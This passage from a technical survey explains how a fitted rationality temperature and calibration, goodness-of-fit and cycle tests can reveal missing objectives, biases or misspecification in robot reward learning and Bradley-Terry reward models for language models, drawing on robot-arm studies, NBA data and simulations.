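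On average, β̂ was higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Estimates were close to zero when the robot lacked the feature. When it had the feature, they varied widely because some people pushed more accurately than others. The effect is small relative to this variation. The F value implies that having the right feature accounts for about 2% of the variance in β̂ that remains after the analysis removes other effects. This difference in averages is good evidence that β̂ carries information about missing features, but it doesn't show that a single β̂ can reliably classify a single push.

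Another 12 people corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Each participant worked with both a standard learner and one that estimated β. The experimenters measured regret, the gap in feature values between the ideal path and the one the robot took.

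When the feature was missing, estimating β lowered regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the two learners (p = 0.9991), so the extra caution did not measurably hurt performance. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot had done the task as they wanted did not differ significantly. This makes sense because a robot that discounts a push it can't explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

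The experiment was easier for the robot than ordinary use would be. The experimenters chose the goal of each task and showed participants the path to teach, so there was no uncertainty about what anyone wanted.

### How later robots use a low β

Later systems use a low β as a trigger for learning a new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot whose β̂ falls below ε stops updating its reward and switches to learning a feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the full procedure. The person teaches the missing feature, and the robot adds it to its list with a weight of zero, then learns from the push it couldn't explain before. The 2022 paper uses the detection method from the earlier work and focuses on how well people can teach features, so it adds little evidence about false alarms.

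Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the idea to a robot arm that a person steers from a keyboard while the robot tries to help. The robot has a list of things the person might be trying to do, each with its own cost function C, and it estimates a separate β for each:

$$\hat\beta_\theta = \frac{t\,k}{2\,\big(C_{\text{so far}} + C_{\text{best finish}} - C_{\text{best overall}}\big)}$$

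The term in brackets measures the cost the person has wasted if that was the goal, much like the wasted effort in a push. The formula includes the number of time steps, t, because a longer movement gives people more chances to stray from the best path. If every β̂ is below ε, the robot concludes that the person's goal isn't on its list.

In one simulated test, the arm moved straight towards a goal that the robot didn't know about. The robot's probability for one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, because the probabilities of the known goals have to add up to 1 even if none of them is right. A robot that acted on that probability would have taken full control and gone to the wrong place. But β̂ stayed low for every known goal, so a robot that used it instead would have left the person in control.

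Zurek and colleagues set the person's share of control to 1/β̂, with a maximum of 1. At β̂ = 4 the person has a quarter of the control, and at 1 or below they have all of it. Because the share depends on the absolute size of β̂, the designer has to choose the units of cost carefully. If the cost is distance to the goal, measuring it in centimetres instead of metres divides the maximum-likelihood β̂ by 100 and could leave a well-understood person with no help.

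### Setting the threshold

For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold ε by running the method on a few simulated trajectories. This is risky because simulated demonstrations can be flawless, while real ones lowered the pooled β to about 1 even when the model included the right feature. Setting the threshold requires examples from real people, and enough of them to show how much β varies.

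The corrections experiment provided such examples. The experimenters knew what each person was trying to correct and could add or remove features afterwards, so they could label every push as explained or unexplained. They fitted a chi-squared distribution to the β̂ values in each group and used Bayes' rule to compare the two distributions for each new push. They did this separately for each feature, because people often change more than one by accident. With labelled data the choice of λ doesn't matter, since λ rescales the examples and the new estimates equally. Other settings still need tuning by hand, and the experimenters list the lack of automatic calibration as a limitation.

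Suppose the designer in the running example knows that careful people have a β of about 1 and sets ε at 0.7. After 100 pairs, the robot would wrongly flag about one in 15 careful people who care only about the table. It would miss about one in eight people who, like the woman, have a second concern it doesn't model. After only 20 pairs, both error rates would be above a quarter. The robot would also flag most people with a true β of 0.45, even if nothing was missing. The designer therefore has to choose a threshold that suits the amount of data as well as the people. Even then, it won't reveal a missing objective if the features are correlated enough to keep the fitted β above the threshold.

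The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common missing objectives are. Bobu and colleagues start with a 50% prior probability that a push is explained. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unexplained pushes and 20% of explained ones. If half of all pushes are unexplained, 80% of its flags are correct, but if only one push in 20 is unexplained, 17% of its flags are correct.

Labelled examples have another limitation that more data won't remove. The experimenters created unexplained pushes by hiding a feature they already knew about. An objective that nobody has thought of might produce quite different pushes, and nobody can collect labelled examples of it in advance.

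*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature. Merker and colleagues reason that a feature's value should stay similar across demonstrations if the person is paying attention to it, and vary if not. To decide how much variation indicates inattention, they simulate a demonstrator for every possible subset of features the person could be attending to. In the robot-arm task, they set β to 80 for the features in the subset and 0 for the rest. This produces labelled examples without any human data, but it relies on the simulated people resembling real ones. The method also assumes that features vary independently, though Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated.

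A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested the next step. Reward improved slightly when the robot named the feature it was unsure about, and fell slightly when it gave no guidance or only showed its current behaviour. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well the detection works with real people.

A separate β for each feature shows which of the robot's known features people neglected, but the robot must already have the list of features. If people were keeping the cup away from their bodies and the robot had no feature for that, it would probably find that the distances to the table and the laptop varied a lot, and ask about those instead.

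## Checking a Bradley-Terry reward model for missing structure

Developers of language models seldom fit a separate temperature, because the scale of a reward model's scores already reflects it. They more often check calibration, but fitting the scale produces good average calibration no matter what the model leaves out. To find missing structure, a developer has to look at particular groups of pairs or compare the reward model with a more flexible predictor.

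### Why overall calibration is weak evidence

Suppose a model assigns pair i a reward difference d_i, and y_i is 1 if the person picked the first option and 0 otherwise. Maximum likelihood chooses the β at which

$$\sum_i d_i\,\big[\,y_i - \sigma(\beta d_i)\,\big] = 0$$

The term in brackets is the residual, the gap between what the person did and the predicted probability. At the best fit, the residuals are uncorrelated with the fitted reward difference. If the predictions were too extreme, people would pick the option with the higher fitted reward less often than predicted, and a lower β would fit better. In the running example every difference is 1, so the equation holds as long as the predicted probability is 61%, the share of pairs in which the woman picks the route nearer the table.

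Statisticians often check calibration by multiplying a model's log-odds by a number c and finding the value of c that best fits the observed choices. This value is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. On the training data the slope is 1 by construction, because if another c fitted better, cβ would have been a better estimate than β. This also holds for a neural reward model that can scale its outputs freely, as long as training has converged and no penalty shrinks the scores. The robot that stopped training early, with β at 0.28, has a slope of 1.6.

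Developers can also restore calibration after training. Liu, Wang and colleagues recalibrated open preference models that might be overconfident. They sorted the predictions into bins and, using half of each dataset, replaced every prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. Rescaling its scores would make even a useless reward model look calibrated. If a model scored every answer at random, the best scale would be zero, and the model would predict 50% for every pair. That prediction is correct on average when the answers appear in random order.

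On held-out data the slope can differ from 1, but mostly because of overfitting. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* uses the slope on new individuals as its main measure of overfitting, in simulations where the fitted model has the correct form. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four models for COVID-19 patients and found slopes from 0.37 to 0.85, which it describes as consistent with overfitting. At a slope of 0.37, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to a real risk of about 75%, leaving aside any overall shift. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, argue that the slope doesn't necessarily measure calibration. They reviewed 40 papers that used the slope, and 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

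If the woman happened to pick the nearer route in 66 of the first 100 pairs, the robot would fit β = 0.66, and its slope on new pairs would be about 0.68. After 10,000 pairs the slope would be very close to 1, but the robot would still have no feature for distance to her body.

### Two calibrated models that miss the structure

Splitting the woman's choices by b exposes the error, where b records whether the nearer route also keeps the cup farther from her body. The robot predicts a 61% chance that she picks the nearer route in every pair, but she picks it 95% of the time in one half of the pairs and 27% in the other. The two 34-point errors cancel out in the average.

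A Bradley-Terry model can also fail when every answer has its own score, because preferences can be cyclic. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time, and each pair appears equally often. The best fit matches each answer's expected number of wins to its actual number. Each answer wins 90% of the time against one rival and 10% against the other, which is half overall, so the fit gives all three the same reward. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, and changing the temperature doesn't change this because β multiplies a reward difference of zero.

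| | Prediction | Average outcome | Outcome within groups | Model's log loss | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing body feature | 61% | 61% | 95% and 27% | 0.668 | 0.387 |
| Cycle of three answers | 50% | 50% | 90% in each pair, going round the cycle | 0.693 | 0.325 |

Averaging over people who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle, but not one this strong. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the three percentages could total at most 200%, and here they total 270%. Something must therefore change from pair to pair, such as which quality of the answers people notice.

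Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that the excess loss of any reward model splits exactly into these two kinds of failure:

$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

Here D is the KL divergence, p is the true probability for a pair and q is the model's prediction. The middle quantity, p̃, is the average of p over all pairs with the same internal representation in the model. Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost. The robot's excess loss of 0.28 is all embedding loss, because both kinds of pair have the same representation. The cycle's excess loss of 0.37 is all agreement cost, because the answers have different representations but no set of scores fits the cycle.

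They illustrate the trade-off with a weaker cycle, in which each preference holds two-thirds of the time. A coarse representation makes two of the three answers identical, so they must get the same score. A finer one distinguishes all three, but the cycle still rules out a perfect fit. In both cases the best model predicts 50% for every pair and has an excess loss of 0.057, so the finer representation only moves that loss from the first term to the second.

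In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and preferences between chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that larger representations lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and that the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. But a model can leave the extra coordinates of a larger representation unused, so increasing the size can't raise the lowest loss achievable on the whole population. An intermediate minimum must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting, limited data or the bounds their theory puts on the rewards.

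### Calibration within groups

The easiest check requires no new model. The developer groups held-out pairs by prompt topic, a feature of the answers, or annotator, then compares the average predicted preference probability with the observed preference frequency in each group.

The order of the answers within each pair matters. Suppose annotators like long answers more than the reward model predicts. If the developer groups pairs by difference in length but orders the answers randomly, the first answer will win 50% of the time in every group, as predicted. The error appears only if the longer answer always comes first. If the developer groups pairs by prompt or annotator instead, they can put the model's predicted winner first.

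A group check can reveal a missing objective even if the developer splits the data by something only correlated with it. Suppose the robot's log includes which side of the table the arm passes on, and this matches b in 80% of pairs. The woman then picks the nearer route 82% of the time on one side and 41% on the other, both far from 61%. But if nothing in the log is related to b, every split gives about 61%, and group checks can't find the missing objective.

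The observed frequency in a small group is noisy, with a standard error of about 7 points for 50 pairs. A developer who tests 100 groups at the usual 5% level should also expect about five false alarms.

*CHARM* (2025) groups answers by the language model that wrote them. It compares how often a reward model prefers one language model's answers to another's with the win rate implied by their Elo scores, which come from human votes on the website Chatbot Arena. The reward model overvalued some language models. After a correction based on only two of them, its scores also correlated better with human preferences on language models not used in the correction. This suggests that the overvalued models share something that causes the bias, though the comparison doesn't identify what it is.

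Sports statisticians have studied the same problem with home advantage, which is a property of the match, not of either team. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) adds such variables to the log-odds and fits the extended model to the 1,230 games of the 2018–19 National Basketball Association (NBA) regular season. The estimated home effect was 0.45 (standard error 0.065), so a home team beats an equal opponent about 61% of the time. A test rejected the model with no home effect (p = 2.1 × 10⁻¹²). Yet the ordinary Bradley-Terry model reproduces every team's total number of wins by construction. Each team plays 41 games at home and 41 away, so the model's errors in home and away games largely cancel out.

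Yan also simulated the effect of omitting such variables. In one simulation, 100 competitors each met once, and two variables with coefficients of 0.3 usually favoured the same side. Omitting one variable biased the estimated strengths, and omitting both biased them more. In another simulation, adding more competitors did not reduce the error of the model without the variable.

Yan compares two models by counting how often each gave the higher probability to what happened. In the simulations, the correct model did so in 58% to 61% of comparisons. The model with home advantage did so in 59% of games in the NBA season and, using estimates from the regular season, in 56% of the 82 playoff games. With so few playoff games, a difference of that size could be chance. The count ignores how much better each prediction was, so a developer should also check the loss.

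### A separate temperature for each group

The developer can also fit a separate β to each group without changing the rewards. As with people who share the same utilities, only the ratios between these coefficients are meaningful, not their absolute sizes.

In the running example, the pairs where the nearer route keeps the cup farther from her body give β = 3, and the other pairs give β = −1. Carelessness can bring a coefficient close to zero but can't make it negative, because someone who chooses at random still picks the better option half the time. A clearly negative coefficient means that the fitted reward ranks the options in that group the wrong way round. A developer who doesn't allow negative coefficients would get β = 0 for the second group and conclude only that its choices are very noisy.

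Fitting a separate β for each group can miss a constant preference, such as a fixed bonus for longer answers regardless of their quality. The developer can catch this by putting the longer answer first in each pair and fitting a constant for each group as well as β.

Research on reward models mostly uses group temperatures to describe annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a coefficient, from 0 for random labelling to 1 for the ideal annotator, and interprets it as commitment to the task. An annotator who cares about something the reward model can't represent would also get a low value. *PEBS* (2026) studies annotators who score answers from 0 to 100, some of whom compress the scale, stretch it or start from a different baseline. It reports that a single reward model can be accurate overall but less accurate for individual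 annotators. To address this, it corrects the scale and offset of each annotator's scores, pulling uncertain estimates towards the group average. Some such pooling is necessary when labels are scarce. With 20 of the woman's choices, the standard error of β is about 0.46, as large as the estimate.

No published study appears to have tested whether a fitted temperature can reveal a missing objective in a language-model reward model. The closest work changes β for other reasons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts it for individual comparisons, so that choices likely to reflect a cognitive bias count for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a model by Daniels-Koch and Freedman in which β depends on both the question and the person answering. A direct test would copy the robot experiments by hiding a criterion that annotators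 were told to apply, retraining the reward model, and checking whether the temperature rises by more than the noise floor.

### Held-out loss against a more flexible predictor

A developer who doesn't know which groups to examine can train a second model to predict the same choices without scoring each answer separately. For example, a language model could read both answers together and output the probability that people prefer the first. If the second model's loss on held-out pairs is clearly lower than the reward model's, the reward model is missing something predictable.

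Dong and colleagues' formula suggests training two such predictors, one on only the reward model's internal representation of the two answers and the other on the full text. The difference in loss between the reward model and the first predictor estimates the agreement cost, and the difference between the two predictors estimates the embedding loss. In the running example, a flexible predictor given only distance to the table can't improve on the robot's loss of 0.668, but one given a camera image of the woman could in principle reach 0.387.

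A large gap is good evidence of missing structure, but a small one may only mean that the second predictor had too little data or lacked the right input. Neither the gap nor repeated questions can distinguish a missing objective from a systematic mistake.

When a small number of items meet repeatedly, as on a leaderboard of language models, the flexible predictor can be a table of observed win rates. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used this baseline in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*. They had 20 language models answer 80 questions in eight categories, with four paraphrases of each question, and two other models judged all 190 pairings. For each category, they checked whether the Bradley-Terry model predicted held-out comparisons worse than the win rates did. They also ran three checks on the data used for fitting: the overall deviance, the largest standardised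 residual and a measure of cycles. They labelled a category "likely misspecified" if it had two or more warnings and "possible" if it had one.

They ran the checks first on all the comparisons and then after keeping only the versions of the questions that produced the fewest cycles:

| Judge | Comparisons kept | Likely misspecified | Possible | No strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All | 2 | 2 | 4 |
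| GPT-5 | Fewest cycles | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | Fewest cycles, limited per question | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Prometheus | All | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Prometheus | Fewest cycles | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Prometheus | Fewest cycles, limited per question | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that filtering makes the data more compatible with a single set of scores. Part of this result follows from the procedure, since they removed the comparisons with the most cycles and one of the checks measures cycles. For Prometheus, one version of the filter slightly increased the number of warnings.

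The Bradley-Terry model had a lower average held-out loss than the win rates in all six rows, by 0.001 to 0.007. This is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because the baseline estimates 190 separate win rates while the Bradley-Terry model estimates only 19 score differences. If each pair had 40 independent comparisons without ties, sampling error would add roughly 0.01 to the baseline's loss. That is more than any of the differences, so a modest misfit could easily go unnoticed.

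Models between these two extremes can help locate the problem. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, keeps one score per item but learns the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. The method alternates between updating the scores and fitting the best non-decreasing curve, so the training error never rises. An older nonparametric version drops the common curve and assumes only a known ranking, in which a higher-ranked item does at least as well against every opponent. Each model in this list can fit everything the one above it can:

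| Predictor | What it assumes | What a lower held-out error than the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One score per item and a logistic curve | |
| Isotonic Bradley-Terry | One score per item and any non-decreasing curve | The logistic shape is wrong, perhaps because of label flips |
| Nonparametric Bradley-Terry | A consistent ranking | No single curve fits all the pairs |
| Separate win rates | Nothing | The choices don't fit any such ranking |

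The error measure in this case should be squared error rather than log loss, because log loss is infinite if the isotonic model predicts a probability of exactly zero and the event happens. A new curve can't recover the woman's second concern either. The robot sees a difference of 1 in every pair, so any curve gives every pair the same prediction.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) ranks LLMs without relying on the Bradley-Terry model. It first predicts preferences for each prompt with any machine-learning method, then calculates ranking scores from the predictions, correcting for prediction errors so that the confidence intervals are valid. One choice of score reproduces the Bradley-Terry result when that model is correct, and another is the average win rate. The method makes a ranking less sensitive to misspecification, but the developer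 still has to choose which score to use.

Some datasets contain several votes on each pair, so a reward model can be checked pair by pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained small ensembles of reward models so that the share of models preferring an answer matched the share of annotators who did. The ensembles matched the votes better than any single deterministic reward model could. But a deterministic model always predicts a unanimous vote, so this doesn't show that an ensemble would beat a Bradley-Terry model, which can predict a split vote.

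### Cyclic residuals

Any single reward function implies that the differences around a loop add up to zero. If A is 2 points better than B and B is 1 point better than C, then C must be 3 points worse than A. A developer can test this by converting observed frequencies into log-odds and adding them up:

$$C = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{1-p_{CA}}$$

where p_AB is how often people prefer A to B. For the 90% cycle, C is 6.6. Xing proves that a Bradley-Terry reward fits the preferences exactly if and only if this sum is zero around every loop. If annotators pay equal attention to every comparison, low attention only shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor, so the sum stays at zero. Uneven attention generally breaks the condition.

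The sum can be far from zero even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. In the version of Xing's example described earlier, majorities of 60%, 60% and 88% give a consistent ranking, but C is 2.0. A developer who only counted cycles among majority preferences would miss the problem that makes Bradley-Terry rank the middle answer first.

Cyclic residuals are a poor way to find an ordinary missing feature. The woman's rewards are consistent, so if every route had its own score, her log-odds would add up to zero around every loop. The sum is not exactly zero if the robot can see only three levels of distance to the table. She picks the nearer level 61% of the time when the levels are one point apart and 74% when they are two points apart, but Bradley-Terry predicts 71% from two steps of 61%. The sum around the loop, C, is then −0.15. The robot would need about 2,400 comparisons between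 each pair of levels for that sum to be twice its standard error. Splitting by b would reveal the same feature in a few dozen pairs.

Chance also produces cycles. If three people toss coins to decide A against B, B against C, and C against A, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. A single cycle is therefore no evidence against the model, and the developer needs repeated comparisons or a formal test. The test also needs data in which cycles are possible. They can't occur when a dataset has only two answers per prompt, or when all the pairs come from one person's ranking of several answers.

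### Goodness-of-fit tests

To run a grouped goodness-of-fit test, the developer squares the difference between the observed and expected number of choices in each group, divides it by the expected variance, and adds up the results. If 100 of the woman's pairs are split evenly by b, the model predicts about 30.5 choices of the nearer route in each half, but she makes about 48 in one and 13 in the other. The statistic is about 49, and anything above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. Many standard tests form groups by predicted probability instead. In this example every pair has the same prediction, so there would be only one group and the statistic would be zero.

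In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests for cycles. Their main tests are for comparisons with a numerical result, such as the margin of victory in a game, and they discuss an extension to Bradley-Terry data. They split the average results into a part that a single set of scores can explain and a cyclic part, then test whether the squared residuals are larger than noise would produce.

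In simulations with 30 items, ten comparisons of every pair and two overlapping cycles, this test detected the problem 82% of the time. The Kendall–Smith test, which counts cycles among majority results, detected it 8% of the time. When some pairs had many more comparisons than others, this test detected a single cycle 11% of the time with all pairs included. Leaving out pairs with fewer than ten comparisons raised that rate to 68%.

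Large datasets make isolated cycles harder to find. Singh and Davidov prove that if the number of cycles grows more slowly than the number of items, a test over all the items eventually can't detect them. The developer can recover some power by naming a small set of suspect items but, as with group calibration, has to know in advance what to check. With six suspects among 30 to 200 items, and half of all possible pairs compared once, Singh and Davidov's test detected the cycles in 42% to 55% of simulations.

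*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) gives a test for ordinary win–lose data that measures how far the pairwise probabilities are from the closest Bradley-Terry model. It bounds the test's rates of false alarms and missed failures, and proves that no test can detect much smaller departures than this one does.

Singh and Davidov rejected the single-score model in all nine NBA seasons they tested, though only narrowly in 2023–24 (p = 0.045). This could mean that some teams have styles of play that trouble particular opponents. But their model has no term for home advantage, and two teams that meet three times can't split the home games evenly, so home advantage may explain part of the misfit. The teams involved in cycles also changed from season to season. For most pairs of seasons, the overlap was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 means identical sets. Two random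 sets of 12 teams out of 30 would overlap by about 0.25.

A reward model can also pass every internal consistency test and still reflect the wrong criteria. Huang and colleagues note that a judge who always favours longer answers or a particular style may produce comparisons with no cycles. The Bradley-Terry model then fits well because it has learned the bias as part of the reward.

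## Ruling out other causes of a high temperature

Suppose the robot fits β = 0.45 to someone's choices, and the designer knows that careful people usually have a β of about 1. A missing objective would explain the low value, but so would carelessness, a habit, an overlooked option or a group of people who want different things. Here are five explanations for the same 61% record, with the results that four tests would give:

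| What explains the 61% | Picks the nearer route when told to | Gives the same answer twice | Picks the nearer route after someone points out both | β fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, β = 0.45 | 61% | 52% | 61% | 0.45 |
| Also cares about distance to her body | 73% | 76% | 61% | 0.45 |
| Cares only about the table, but habitually picks routes farther from her | 61% | 76% | 61% | 0.45 |
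| Overlooks the nearer route in one pair in six | 61% | 67% | 73% | 0.45 |
| A group in which 74% want the cup nearer the table and 26% want it farther away | 73% | 61% | 61% | 1 or −1 |

Everyone except the careless person has a true β of 1. The fourth row is for a person who overlooks the same routes each time. If her lapses were random, she would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time, as the careless person does.

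No single test identifies the cause, but each row has a different combination of results. The tests need a fair amount of data. If the designer gives people 100 choices on the assigned task and sets the cutoff at 67, about one person in ten will be misclassified. The assigned task also relies on people setting their own goals aside. A woman who keeps the cup away from her body even when told to think only about the table will get the same 61% as someone with a habit.

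### Biases in planning

A habit is one kind of systematic bias, an error that keeps pushing choices in the same direction. Ghosal and colleagues tested how well a fitted β can stand in for a bias. Their simulated people crossed a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. They chose moves with β = 1, but based their choices on distorted estimates of long-run value. There were three distortions:

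- Under myopia, the person discounts later rewards too heavily.
- Under extremal bias, the person judges a path largely by its most intense moment instead of its total reward.
- Under optimism, the person overestimates the chance that a move will turn out well. Pessimism is the reverse.

For optimism, the person plans with the wrong probabilities for the next state s′:

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp\!\big(\tau\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\,]\big)$$

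Here V is the value the person expects from the next state onwards. At τ = 0 the person is unbiased, and a larger τ means more optimism.

Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner with β fixed at 1, one with β fitted on tasks with known rewards, and one given the exact bias. They scored each by its regret, scaled so that 0 means performing as well as if the true reward were known and 1 means performing at chance. Fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias. It didn't help under optimism, where regret rose as τ moved away from zero. Even where fitting helped, it often left regret well above that of the learner given the exact bias.

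In a further test, the simulated people were both myopic and extremal. With β = 1, regret was 0.37. Fitting β reduced it to 0.11, and using the correct bias model gave 0.05 (each ± about 0.1). Fitting β also helped a lot when myopic people compared pairs of paths, but very little when they could only stop the robot partway.

The same researchers then had seven people give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. To learn each reward, the researchers used a β fitted on the other four. Using the fitted β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

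These people knew what reward to pursue, so a missing objective can't explain why their demonstrations were noisy. A designer who saw only the demonstrations might still have looked for one. Comparing types of feedback helps avoid this mistake. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a false belief about where a move will lead affects demonstrations, which require planning, but not comparisons between finished paths. If β is unusually low only for demonstrations, the likely cause is poor planning or awkward controls. A missing objective should lower it for comparisons too, if the paths differ in the missing feature. Myopia is harder to rule out this way, because a myopic person may also undervalue the later part of a finished path.

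### When β can absorb a bias

Ghosal and colleagues argue that treating a bias as noise is useful even though it is wrong. They also give a proof that helps explain why underestimating β is safer than overestimating it. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards at any β, so a low β leaves the learner less certain but doesn't mislead it.

Their results include two exceptions. Underestimating β increased the error in the inferred reward weights, though it barely affected the robot's behaviour. It was also harmful when the robot chose its own questions. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and a robot that assumed 1 for both misjudged which questions would be most informative.

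Before using a β from assigned tasks as a baseline for ordinary choices, the designer needs to know that β is similar across rewards. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulation by calculating the best-fitting β for every reward in their set, assuming unlimited demonstrations, and measuring how much those values varied. The variance was low at every level of myopia but higher under optimism. An optimistic person's β could therefore be normal on an assigned task and low in ordinary use even if no objective is missing. Calibrating on several goals would show how much the person's β varies.

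A stable β doesn't guarantee that the learner can recover the true reward. Under severe myopia (a discount factor of 0.1), β hardly varied between rewards and the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour almost perfectly. The learner with a fitted β still did worse than the one that was given the bias, because every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well. Under extreme optimism or pessimism (τ = ±40), no candidate fitted well, even though the true reward was among them. A robot that infers a missing objective whenever no candidate fits could raise a false alarm here.

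### The cost of modelling people wrongly

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. When the learner knew how the person was irrational, seven of the eight kinds, at some level of severity, made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. This happens because biased behaviour can vary more with the reward. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way under all four, which revealed almost nothing. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, which revealed about half the information needed to identify the reward.

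When the learner instead assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, this wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself, and the learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. With 64 equally likely rewards, ignoring the behaviour gives the true one a probability of 1 in 64, so the learner's beliefs were sometimes less accurate than a blind guess. In one example, a myopic person walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one is too far away for them to plan for. The learner infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. Here the bias distorts the inferred reward, and the temperature may look normal.

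Chan and colleagues did not fit β but set it to 10, which allows for few human errors. Part of the damage probably came from overconfidence, which a fitted β would have reduced. They also found that a learner given the type of bias but not its severity often did much better than one using the Boltzmann assumption, and that even modelling the wrong form of myopia helped.

Before adding features, a designer with a low β can also fit a rough model of myopia or another likely bias and check whether it predicts held-out choices better. A large improvement makes bias a more likely explanation but doesn't prove it, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate rewards from biases.

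Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

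In this contrived construction, the reward depends on a number θ between 0 and 1, and the learner sees a single action. The person follows the Boltzmann model except when θ is below 0.001, when they are a billion times more likely to choose an action within a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never choose from it, so their behaviour barely differs from the model. But the observed action is overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, and a learner using the ordinary Boltzmann model misses this evidence.

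Hong and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result under an extra assumption. The log-probability of each action must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some amount c, for both the person and the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\,\big]$$

where θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ is the inferred one. The right-hand side contains the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour π* and the model's prediction π̃ at the true reward. Halving this divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

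This helps explain why fitting β can compensate for a bias. With enough data from a task with a known reward, maximum likelihood minimises the average divergence on the right-hand side of the bound. But the bound also depends on c. When many rewards predict nearly the same behaviour, the log-probabilities are almost flat, so c is small and the bound is weak. This happened under severe myopia, where the model fitted well but the learner couldn't tell the rewards apart.

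The bound is more useful for its direction than its size. For myopia, Hong and colleagues show that the average divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and actual discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 40. If the model gives every action at least a 1% chance, the divergence can't exceed 4.6 anyway.

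A missing feature can also break the assumption about curvature. In the running example, averaging over distance to the woman's body makes the log-probability of the nearer route curve slightly upwards around her true table weight of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. The divergence is only 0.034, but if the robot keeps β at 1, it estimates the table weight as 0.45 instead of 1.

To test the idea on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a game of landing a small spacecraft, and trained a model to imitate them. People often failed to compensate for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was, and its error shrank as its assumed pilot became more like the human one. This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the assumed pilot by mixing in the imitation model that stood for the people. A designer who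 doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't improve it this way.

### Options the person never noticed

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

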